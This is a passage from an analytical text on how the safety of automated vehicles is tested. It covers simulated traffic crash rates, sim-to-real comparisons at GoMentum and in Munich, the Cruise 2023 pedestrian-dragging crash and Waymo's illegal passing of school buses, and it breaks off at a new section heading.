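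In a virtual copy of Mcity, the resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. As with the roundabout, the close match mostly shows that the adjustment worked. The target may also be too low, partly because crashes are underreported and partly because the statewide figure covers long stretches of open road, while Mcity has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts in a small area. The Ann Arbor roundabout, which has an unusually high crash rate, had about 195 crashes per million miles driven within it.

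A traffic model that perfectly matches human crash rates could still give the wrong crash rate for an ADS. In this invented example, two models contain the same dangerous cut-in but differ in how often it happens and how well human drivers handle it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins per million miles | 30 | 300 |
| Human drivers crash in | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
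| The ADS crashes in | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| ADS crashes per million miles | 0.6 | 6 |

Both models fit the human crash record perfectly, but the ADS is five times safer than human drivers in model A and twice as dangerous in model B.

### Checking behaviour that is rare in the data

Near misses can help distinguish such models. Model A has 27 near misses per million miles and model B has 297, so a million miles of recordings would easily show which was closer to reality. Yan and colleagues' near-miss comparison is therefore arguably better evidence than their matching crash rate. It isn't enough on its own, because near misses and crashes may happen in different ways. In the German motorway study, emergency braking avoided more of the crashes built from near misses than of the real crashes.

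Another option is to rely on a theory of why people make mistakes. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, noted that driving data often leave out rare behaviour. They estimated its probability from a theory of bounded rationality, which describes how people make decisions with limited information and time. A theory can assign a probability to behaviour that nobody has recorded, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the theory.

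A stricter test would be to tune the traffic to the crash records of some junctions and then predict the crash rates of others. It would also help to simulate an ADS that already has a long driverless record, such as Waymo's, and compare its predicted crash rate with the real one, though that would require the company's cooperation.

Until someone does this, testers can at least report how much their results depend on their assumptions. If they have saved the details of each run, they can double or halve the natural probability of a manoeuvre and recalculate the weights without rerunning the simulations. A conclusion that holds across a range of plausible frequencies is much more credible than one that depends on a single fitted value.

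### Autoware's crash rate

Liu and colleagues used the error-prone traffic to test Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source software, over about 3,500 laps of virtual Mcity. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The software received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that perception errors would cause.

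That conclusion does not depend on an accurate traffic model, because Autoware would still crash hundreds of times as often as human drivers if the true rate were half or twice the estimate. The same error would matter far more for an ADS about as safe as human drivers, which is when a regulator would most need an accurate estimate. The result is also weak evidence for the value of importance sampling, because about 14,000 miles of plain simulation could have measured such a high crash rate to within 30%.

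The group also gave Autoware a scenario test, called a Driver Licensing Test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2025 version of the work. Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian in 79% of the runs in which one crossed away from a crosswalk, but the testers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so this figure can't be converted into crashes per mile.

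The simulated traffic also exposed faults that nobody had designed a scenario to find. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then stopped permanently. The group reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Such faults are useful to find even if the traffic model has the wrong crash rate, since a developer can fix them without knowing how often they would occur.

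## Running the same tests in simulation and on a track

A simulator may show faults that the real car does not have, or miss ones that it does. Engineers can check for this by running the same software through the same scenario in simulation and on a track, then comparing the results. An early attempt took place at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California.

### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station

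In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running a January 2019 version of Baidu's Apollo. They built a virtual copy of the test site's streets from laser scans and photographs, then loaded it into an open-source simulator.

In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and walks on. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds. A program drew values at random from these three ranges and simulated 1,294 combinations. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the limit left only 0.4 metres between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead. About 2% of the simulations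 were unsafe.

The researchers chose seven of these cases for the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Another two had been safe, and so had other cases with similar values. The remaining three were marginal, meaning they had been safe but had values close to those of unsafe cases. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up the test and another half day completing the runs.

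| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 1 | 14 | 15 |

In one of the six unsafe track runs, the car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. In four others, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first, and in the remaining run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

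The table contains two kinds of error. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term false confidence for a real failure that did not appear in simulation, which happened in one of the 15 runs predicted to be safe. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not recur in reality, which happened in three of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe. False alarms waste engineers' time and may lead them to change software that was working. False confidence is more dangerous because it can leave a fault in a car that is about to go on the road.

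### What 23 track runs can establish

Both error rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. One hidden failure in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%, and three false alarms in eight runs are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 76%. These ranges are too narrow because they were calculated as if the 23 runs were independent, when they were repeats of seven cases, all with the same car at the same junction.

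The table is also a poor guide to the share of all real failures that simulation would reveal, because the researchers deliberately chose many unsafe cases. About 26 of the original 1,294 simulations were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If five in eight of the unsafe cases failed on the track, they would include about 16 real failures. If one in 15 of the safe cases also failed, simulation would have missed about 85. The estimate of 85 is probably much too high, since the only hidden failure came from a marginal case and all five runs of the clearly safe cases were safe. But even if only one safe case in 100 failed on the track, there would be about 13 hidden failures, almost as many as the 16 among the unsafe cases.

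The results also depend on the safety limit. In the case that led to the collision, the simulated car came within 2.23 metres of the pedestrian. With a limit of 2.2 metres instead of 2.5, that simulation would have passed and the collision would have counted as false confidence.

Engineers can reduce false confidence by requiring a larger margin in simulation, but they then get more false alarms. In the case with the hidden failure, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 metres on one of its three runs. To flag that case in advance, engineers would have to set the simulated limit at about 5.9 metres. Six of the seven cases would then fail in simulation, and false alarms would rise from 3 to 15.

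Fremont and colleagues concluded that simulation was an effective way to choose track tests. The evidence supports this, because five of the eight runs chosen as likely failures were unsafe, compared with 2% of the original simulations. Fremont and colleagues also said their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

### One street in Munich with three sets of images

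A more recent comparison used a public street instead of a track. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) drove a Volkswagen research car along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich, with three bends and parked cars narrowing the lane. A neural network steered the car using images from a front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h.

The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, and used the same network to steer a virtual car. The network received CARLA's own computer graphics in some runs and images made by Gaussian splatting in others. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to photographs, so that a computer can draw the scene from other positions.

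| | Runs failed | Share of the route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real street | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA's own images | 3 of 3 | 20–23% |
| Gaussian-splatting images | 0 of 3 | 100% |

With CARLA's own images, the virtual car left the road twice and crashed once. All three failures were false alarms, and none occurred with better images.

The experiment could not reveal false confidence because the real car never failed. A simulator in which every car always passed would have matched the three real runs just as well. Three successes are also weak evidence that the network is reliable, because a network that failed on half its drives would still complete three in a row one time in eight. Jannussi and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

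Even with the better images, the virtual car did not follow the real car's path closely. It was outside the driving corridor at 67% of the recorded points, by about half a metre on average, whereas the real car never left it. Both completed the route, but the results might have differed on a street with a parked car half a metre further out.

### Six places where simulation and reality can differ

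Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts: the scene, other road users, sensing, localisation, vehicle motion and computing. Each part can be real or simulated. An error in any part can change the result, and a test may have errors in several.

The scene includes the road, buildings and weather. In the Munich reconstruction, Jannussi and colleagues compared the area that each kind of object covered in simulated and real views. They divided the overlap by the combined area, so a perfect match would score 1. The road scored 0.85, but the cars scored only 0.58, partly because the software placed them inaccurately. For a test of steering between parked cars, the cars' score probably matters more. Weather is harder to copy. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, argues that researchers need to know whether they can measure a gap between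 simulation and reality, and whether that gap affects the test's conclusions.

The behaviour of other road users can matter even more, as the Michigan group found when it tested one vehicle in two kinds of simulated traffic. Track tests also reproduce this behaviour imperfectly. At GoMentum, the platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person triggered it at the end of a countdown. The dummy moved at 1 metre per second, so starting it half a second late would have put it half a metre behind its simulated counterpart. Some of the mismatches in the table may therefore be due to the track equipment and not the simulator.

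In the Munich experiment, the two simulated versions differed only in their images, yet one failed every run and the other failed none, so the experiment isolates the effect of sensing unusually well. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated computer-generated cabin scenes in a real parked car and gave an AI model both versions of 53 images. The model's answers were right or wrong in the same way for 89% of the features compared. That is encouraging for checks of single images, but in driving, one wrong answer can move the car and change every image that follows.

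Localisation is the vehicle's estimate of its own position. The GoMentum car had satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres, but the team logged accurate paths for only four track tests, which limited how many they could compare with simulation. When they placed the virtual car at the real starting point, Apollo would not drive, so they had to move the car slightly. None of the 235 studies in a survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues treated localisation as a main aspect of the gap between simulation and reality, although seven examined how a vehicle estimates its position.

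To study vehicle motion, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of the four logged tests five more times, using the pedestrian's actual timing. This should have removed any error from the hand-operated trigger. They measured the worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths on a scale where one metre or one second counts as 1. The average mismatch was between 5 and 11, depending on the test. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

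The choice of measure can hide such errors. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes how Daza and colleagues ran the same planning and control software in CARLA and on a real road, then calculated the correlation between the two for signals such as steering angle and sideways error. Correlation shows whether two signals rise and fall together, but not whether they are the same size. If a simulated car drifts 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from its path where the real one drifts 30, 60 and 90, the correlation is perfect, even though the real car might leave its lane while the simulated one stays inside it.

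Differences in computing and timing can change the result even when everything else is identical. At GoMentum, the five repeats of each simulation differed by 1.1 to 3.7 on the same scale. The simulator always behaves the same way given the same inputs, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The real car also used a different computer. An average delay does not fully describe such effects. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) points out that a racing controller can record a competitive lap time even though some of its computations finish very late. At 30 mph, a car travels another 1.3 metres for each extra tenth of a second of delay.

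### When two simulators disagree

Developers often use a simple, fast simulator for most tests and a detailed, slow one for the rest. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds to test how often the two kinds agree.

They used two driving systems from research vehicles, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Autoware Mini is a small version of Autoware. In the simple simulator, it received the exact positions of obstacles, and a basic formula moved the car. In CARLA, it had to detect obstacles from simulated laser returns, and the car had more realistic physics. FrenetiX plans a vehicle's path, and they tested it on a simulated motorway in a different pair of simulators.

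The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. Most of these matching results were passes. The system failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, which is less than a tenth of the scenarios where it failed in at least one. Simulators can therefore have a fairly high overall agreement rate and still disagree about nearly all failures.

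In one scenario, another car cut in ahead of Autoware Mini. Sorokin and colleagues used a search program that changes scenarios step by step to make them more dangerous. Searches in the simple simulator ran an average of about 610 tests each, but none of their failures were confirmed in CARLA. Searches in CARLA ran about 320 tests each and found an average of 129 failures.

Simple simulators can still save time if engineers know when to trust them. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a simple simulator and a detailed one would agree, then used the simple one only where the program predicted agreement. In the same amount of time, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulators alone, but it also missed some. Some scenarios had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed. When the team ran a sample of them in the detailed one, 20%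 failed in the emergency-braking test with a pedestrian and 16% in the motorway test.

Here, "confirmed" means only that the failure also occurred in the more detailed simulator. More detail may make a simulator more realistic, but two simulators can have the same flaw, such as pedestrians who never hesitate, so agreement between them can't replace a real test.

### What researchers measure and what practitioners trust

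In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a survey of 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 76% tried to reduce the gap, for example with better sensor models, more realistic traffic or real equipment connected to a simulator, and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation.

The survey sorted most of those measurements into four groups: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measures from more than one group. Of these, nine covered at least three groups, and three covered all four. Only eight studies reported how often a system passed or failed a test, or how often a driver had to take over.

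Even a study with several measures may not show that a test result would hold on the road. Researchers might find that new images look more realistic and that the simulated car's speed is closer to the real one, without showing that the images improved the speed match or that either change would turn a pass into a fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for collections of paired tests that report all four combinations of simulated and real results, like the GoMentum table, and that separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. Their survey covers only peer-reviewed papers in English since 2018, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

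For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. They found seven of them through their own contacts. They relied on what the practitioners said and did not inspect their tests. The interviews are a useful source of problems and practices, but they can't show how common these are in the industry.

The interviewees judged a simulator by what they wanted to test with it. A simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing whether the car can detect a pedestrian in deep shadow. The Munich results fit this view. CARLA's own images were useless for testing a network that steers by camera, but the same virtual street might have been adequate for testing a planner that receives the positions of the parked cars directly.

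Some problems appear only after the software moves to the vehicle. One interviewee explained that a neural network may behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it to run on the car's smaller computer. Simulating the original network would not reveal this difference, even with realistic streets and sensors. Another interviewee described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, which makes a single paired test unreliable. Song and colleagues found that companies combine simulation with hardware tests and driving on test tracks and public roads, but have no reliable way to tell when their scenarios are realistic or complete enough.

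### Correcting simulated results with real ones

An imperfect simulator can still reduce real testing if engineers know how its results relate to real ones. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a statistical method to do this, using a small number of scenarios with both real and simulated results and many more with only simulated results.

Suppose a company tests a car in the same 100 scenarios in simulation and on a track. The car fails 20 scenarios in simulation, and on the track it fails 10 of those 20 and no others. The company then simulates another 10,000 scenarios of the same kind, and the car fails 25% of them. Since half of the simulated failures in the paired tests also happened on the track, the best estimate of the real failure rate is about 12.5%. The 100 track tests alone would have given 10%, because they happened to include slightly too few difficult scenarios.

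The saving depends on the correlation between real and simulated results, ρ. With far more simulations than real tests:

share of real tests saved ≈ ρ²

In the example the correlation ρ is 0.67, so the company needs about 44% fewer real tests for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.3 it would need only 9% fewer. The simulator does not have to be accurate, because the paired tests correct for its errors, but the paired scenarios must represent the driving that the company wants to assess.

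The method is less helpful for rare crashes. If the real car fails once in 100,000 scenarios, 100 paired tests will almost certainly contain no real failure, so the company can't learn which simulated failures would also happen in the real car. Luo and colleagues say that their method is only one part of validation and that developers must also examine rare extremes and known types of failure.

### Learned simulators and world models

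Gaussian splatting and several other techniques learn to produce sensor data from recordings of real driving. A world model goes further by using a neural network to generate the whole scene over time, including what the sensors would record as the automated vehicle moves. Waymo has announced one that generates data for several sensors at once. Some practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed expected such models to bring training, simulation and testing closer together.

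Developers usually measure the realism of these systems by comparing images. In the Munich study, Gaussian splatting reduced a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images by 85%, from 245.9 to 37.7. That measure compares whole collections, so it might hardly change if a child were missing from a few frames, even though the omission could affect whether a car brakes in time.

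The comparison also used camera positions from the recorded drive, which had supplied the training images. Once the network was steering, the virtual car strayed from that path, and the simulator had to draw views that the camera had never recorded, so there were no real images to compare them with. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise point out that matching a recording does not show what happens in a learned simulator when the automated vehicle does something else. They suggest testing new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, and whether the scene stays consistent over time and across sensors. They add that researchers should not test a simulator on its training data.

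Other road users are particularly hard to simulate. The Munich reconstruction contained parked cars but no moving ones, so it could not be used to test whether a driver would give way or a pedestrian would step back. A world model can generate such reactions, but a reaction that looks natural on video may still be too helpful or too hostile, as in the Michigan traffic models. The interviewees also said that materials, reflections and objects that change shape are still hard to reproduce with Gaussian splatting.

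The Munich study compared simulated test results with real ones, and all three runs with learned images agreed with the real runs. But every result was a pass, and all the runs were at one low speed on one street. Stronger evidence would include scenarios that the real vehicle fails, to check whether it also fails them in simulation.

It would also need many more runs. Suppose engineers wanted to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 tests passed in simulation would be failed on the track. By the rule in RAND's calculation, they would have to repeat about 300 simulated passes on the track without a failure. At GoMentum's pace of about 25 runs in half a day, that would take about 12 half-days of driving, plus time to set up each scenario. The result would apply only to the kinds of scenario tested. A major change to the driving software, sensors or simulator could make some of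 the comparisons out of date, and engineers would then have to decide which to repeat.

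## Cruise's 2023 crash and Waymo's school-bus violations as tests of both methods

Track tests can check a simulator's results only for scenarios that somebody has thought of. Two known failures can be used to examine what crash rates and simulation could have revealed beforehand. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. From 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, without hitting anyone.

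### The crash in San Francisco

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two firms' reports.

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

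| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It is now doing 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
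| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres. |

Exponent found that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A car braking at 0.8 g from 18.4 mph needs 4.3 of the 6.6 metres to stop, so the brakes would have had to engage within about 0.27 seconds, and few attentive people could react that fast.

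But the Nissan's collision with the woman gave the car an earlier warning. A driver who braked one second after that collision would have stopped more than 10 metres short. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Exponent also listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. These findings are compatible, because the car did not need to foresee the Nissan's collision to slow down after it. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them.

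The dragging had a different cause. At impact the woman was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. A side camera captured her lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The car stopped early only because a wheel slipped against her, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the cause was a gap in the design.

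### Cruise's first million miles

Five days before the crash, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) had presented a new human benchmark for Cruise. It came from 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, excluding some faster roads, such as those with limits above 35 mph. UMTRI's *groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) argues that national databases of police-reported crashes cannot give a suitable rate for this kind of city driving. The study instead used recordings of ordinary driving in an area matching the one where Cruise first operated.

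Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with this benchmark. It estimated that its cars had 65% fewer collisions overall, 94% fewer in which they were the primary contributor and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. General Motors and Cruise supported the study, but the benchmark matched the fleet's driving better than a national average did.

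The comparison was informative about minor collisions because they are common. Cruise estimated that human drivers have one collision in fewer than 20,000 miles, or more than 50 per million miles. A 65% reduction from 50 leaves about 18 per million miles, which is enough collisions to show a large difference.

Severe injuries are much rarer. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, average human drivers have an 81% chance of completing a million miles without one. Even if Cruise's first million miles included no serious injury, that record would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per million, about 14 times the benchmark. A fault that seriously injured someone every 5 million miles would by itself cause serious injuries at nearly the human rate, yet it would have an 82% chance of causing none in the first million miles.

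The crash would hardly have changed Cruise's result either. Adding one collision to the 18 lowers the reduction from 65% to 63%. The 94% figure might not have changed, since an analyst could reasonably call the Nissan's driver the primary contributor. The dragging doesn't add to a count of collisions, although it was the part an attentive human driver would have avoided most easily.

Crash data also depend on what a company discloses. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that the state did so partly because, at a meeting the morning after the crash, the company had not disclosed the dragging.

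### What a simulation would have needed to include

Most of the simulations of past crashes described so far would have missed this sequence. Waymo's Chandler study simulated only the first two parties to collide, here the Nissan and the woman. The German reconstructions end at the first collision, which in this case happened before the robotaxi became involved, so they also cannot show what a car does after it hits something.

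Even a simulation that continued past the impact might have missed the dragging. If the simulator gave the planning software the positions of nearby people, that data would include the person under the car. Engineers would have to simulate what the sensors could still detect and how a body moves after two impacts to reproduce the real mistake. More simply, they could put a dummy under a stationary car on a test track and check whether the car stays still.

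It is unclear whether Cruise had tried anything similar, because both firms excluded safety-engineering practices from their reviews. But Quinn Emanuel recorded that staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This suggests, but does not prove, that Cruise had not treated the sequence as something to design for.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

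American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta passed a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened already, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because all 519 of its buses have cameras. It had recorded 24 that school year by mid-January 2026 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos (The Independent, *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, 2026). Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations there since May 2025 (*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless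 Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026), though a later Reuters report gives six.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to two conflicting functions. The cars were designed to wait for a school bus, but also to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", a group that included school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a bus, calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Atlanta's count starts in May, so any violations before the August release must have had another cause.

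Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, after noticing that their cars were passing buses more often. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

In a memo of 20 November, the Austin district said five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. These are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later violations are harder to attribute to that delay. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB mentions another on 14 January.

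NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January an empty Waymo stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had detected that it might need to wait, so it could have passed a test of the driving software alone.

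The district had also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test in early December. Waymo said it was collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. Such data could help the cars recognise a bus but would not expose a remote worker's mistake. The district reported two or three more violations after the test.

Waymo said in January that its performance had improved materially, but Austin's figures can't confirm this. Twenty of the 24 violations happened in roughly the first 16 weeks of school, or about 1.25 a week. The other four happened in the next five weeks, or 0.8 a week, but those weeks included the Christmas holidays.

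On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a new one, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If that total includes the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the original fault, at least 13 incidents must have happened later, compared with the five later incidents whose dates are public.

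NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and the NTSB has not announced a probable cause. Waymo told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and cities whose buses lack cameras can't issue many citations.

### A violation without a collision

None of these incidents adds a crash to Waymo's record. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 24 passes would have about a 98% chance of injuring nobody. The lack of collisions is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is safe, and a fleet could keep passing school buses illegally for a long time before its injury rate changed.

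A scenario test could have found the original fault, but only if it required the car to stay stopped until the bus turned off its lights and retracted its arm. If the test ended once the car had stopped, a car that later drove off would pass. Engineers would also have to repeat the test for each release, because the August update changed the car's behaviour around buses without changing the rule about priority vehicles. Waymo's recall report does not say whether the company had such a test.

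Bus cameras provide an unusually fair comparison with human drivers because they record both in the same way. The district told FOX 7 Austin that it had issued more than 7,000 violations in total. If that covers the same months as Waymo's 24, Waymo accounted for about 1 in 290. Its cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 1 in 290 of the encounters with stopped buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo as confident that it is "superior to human drivers" around school buses and says that its cars encounter thousands of them weekly nationwide. Nobody outside the company can check the claim of superiority without the number of encounters in Austin.

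The district pointed out that about 98% of people who received a citation did not receive a second. Comparing them with a whole fleet is unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. The figure still shows why repeated violations matter, since a citation may persuade a driver to be more careful, but an automated fleet changes only when the company finds and corrects the cause.

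### Hazard analysis and scenario coverage

Engineers can look for dangerous behaviour without a crash to reconstruct. In a hazard analysis, they ask when each action the vehicle can perform would cause harm. Pulling over, for example, is harmful if someone is under the car. This leads to the rule that the car must not move after a possible collision with a person until someone has checked. The rule would have prevented the dragging, even if nobody had imagined a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the next lane. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving.

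That remedy failed in Austin, where the car did wait for a remote answer but received a wrong one. A good hazard analysis would therefore include the remote staff, what they can see and how long they have to decide. A rule that keeps cars stationary can also create another hazard. San Francisco officials had complained that Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and traffic. The method identifies such conflicts but does not estimate how likely they are, and it can miss a danger that none of the analysts recognise.

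Scenario coverage measures how much of a list of situations a company has tested, but a company with a high score may not have tested them in combination. Cruise's crash combined a pedestrian in the road, a collision between two other road users, a person thrown into the robotaxi's lane, a person under the car and a pull-over manoeuvre. A company could test each of these separately and report full coverage. A list of 20 conditions would have 15,504 combinations of five. Many would be impossible or harmless, but someone has to decide which ones to test.

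Recorded driving gives some idea of how much is missing from the list. A standard statistical estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all encounters recorded

Suppose a company has recorded 2 million encounters, and 40 types of encounter have appeared only once. About 1 in 50,000 future encounters should then be of a type it has not seen. If its fleet has a million encounters a week, about 20 of them would be new types. The estimate depends on how finely the company divides encounters into types, and it applies only while the fleet keeps driving in similar conditions. It also does not measure how dangerous the new encounters are.

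Broad scenario categories can also miss specific hazards. In May 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they could not cross. In another recall, NHTSA said Waymo's cars might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. A list with entries for rain and roadworks could easily omit both situations. While developing a remedy for the second fault, Waymo restricted motorway driving, which reduces the risk without engineers having to list every layout of cones and barriers.

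### Near misses and violations as early warnings

Companies can also monitor violations and near misses in the hope that they will rise before crashes do. Waymo found the first known case of the school-bus fault this way on 22 September, although nobody had issued a citation for it. Every car had the fix eight weeks later. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time without a related collision, so crash statistics alone would not have exposed the fault.

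Predicting the number of crashes from these events is much harder, because it also requires knowing how likely each event is to become a crash, and that likelihood can change. An update could halve the number of near misses but make each one four times as likely to end in a crash, which would double the crash rate. The ratio of crashes to such events among human drivers is also a poor guide to an automated system, which may react faster but misunderstand different things.

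The crashes built from near misses in the German motorway study were easier to avoid than real ones, so near misses may not resemble crashes closely enough for accurate predictions. Cruise's figures raise a similar doubt about using collisions with a meaningful risk of injury as an early indicator of serious harm. Cruise estimated that it had 74% fewer of these collisions. One severe crash does not refute that estimate, but the dragging came from a mistake after impact that a count of ordinary collisions was unlikely to reveal.

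Violations and near misses are therefore better for finding faults, and for comparing software releases when exposure is also measured, than for estimating a death rate.

### The argument that overall harm is lower

Waymo replied to the Austin complaints by citing its low rate of injuries to pedestrians. A service can have a serious fault and still injure fewer people than the human drivers it replaces. Waymo's fleet as a whole probably does injure fewer people, given its 82% reduction in injury crashes. Cruise had only a million miles of data, which was too little to make the same argument about severe injuries.

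Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend driving for about eight hours on school days, and the company refused. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles in Austin than human drivers would. If they drove 100,000 miles a week there during those hours, replacing human drivers mile for mile, they would prevent about one injury crash a month. At 1.25 illegal school-bus passes a week, about one pass in five would have to injure someone to cancel that benefit. The mileage is hypothetical, and a serious injury to a child should count for more than a minor one, but a suspension could plausibly cause more injuries than it prevents.

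The argument is much weaker as a reason to tolerate the fault. If a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year and a fault causes two, correcting the fault makes the service even safer. A lower injury total also does not show that children near school buses are safer, because encounters with school buses make up a tiny part of the driving. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to conduct a recall.

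## How vehicle approval rules combine the two kinds of evidence

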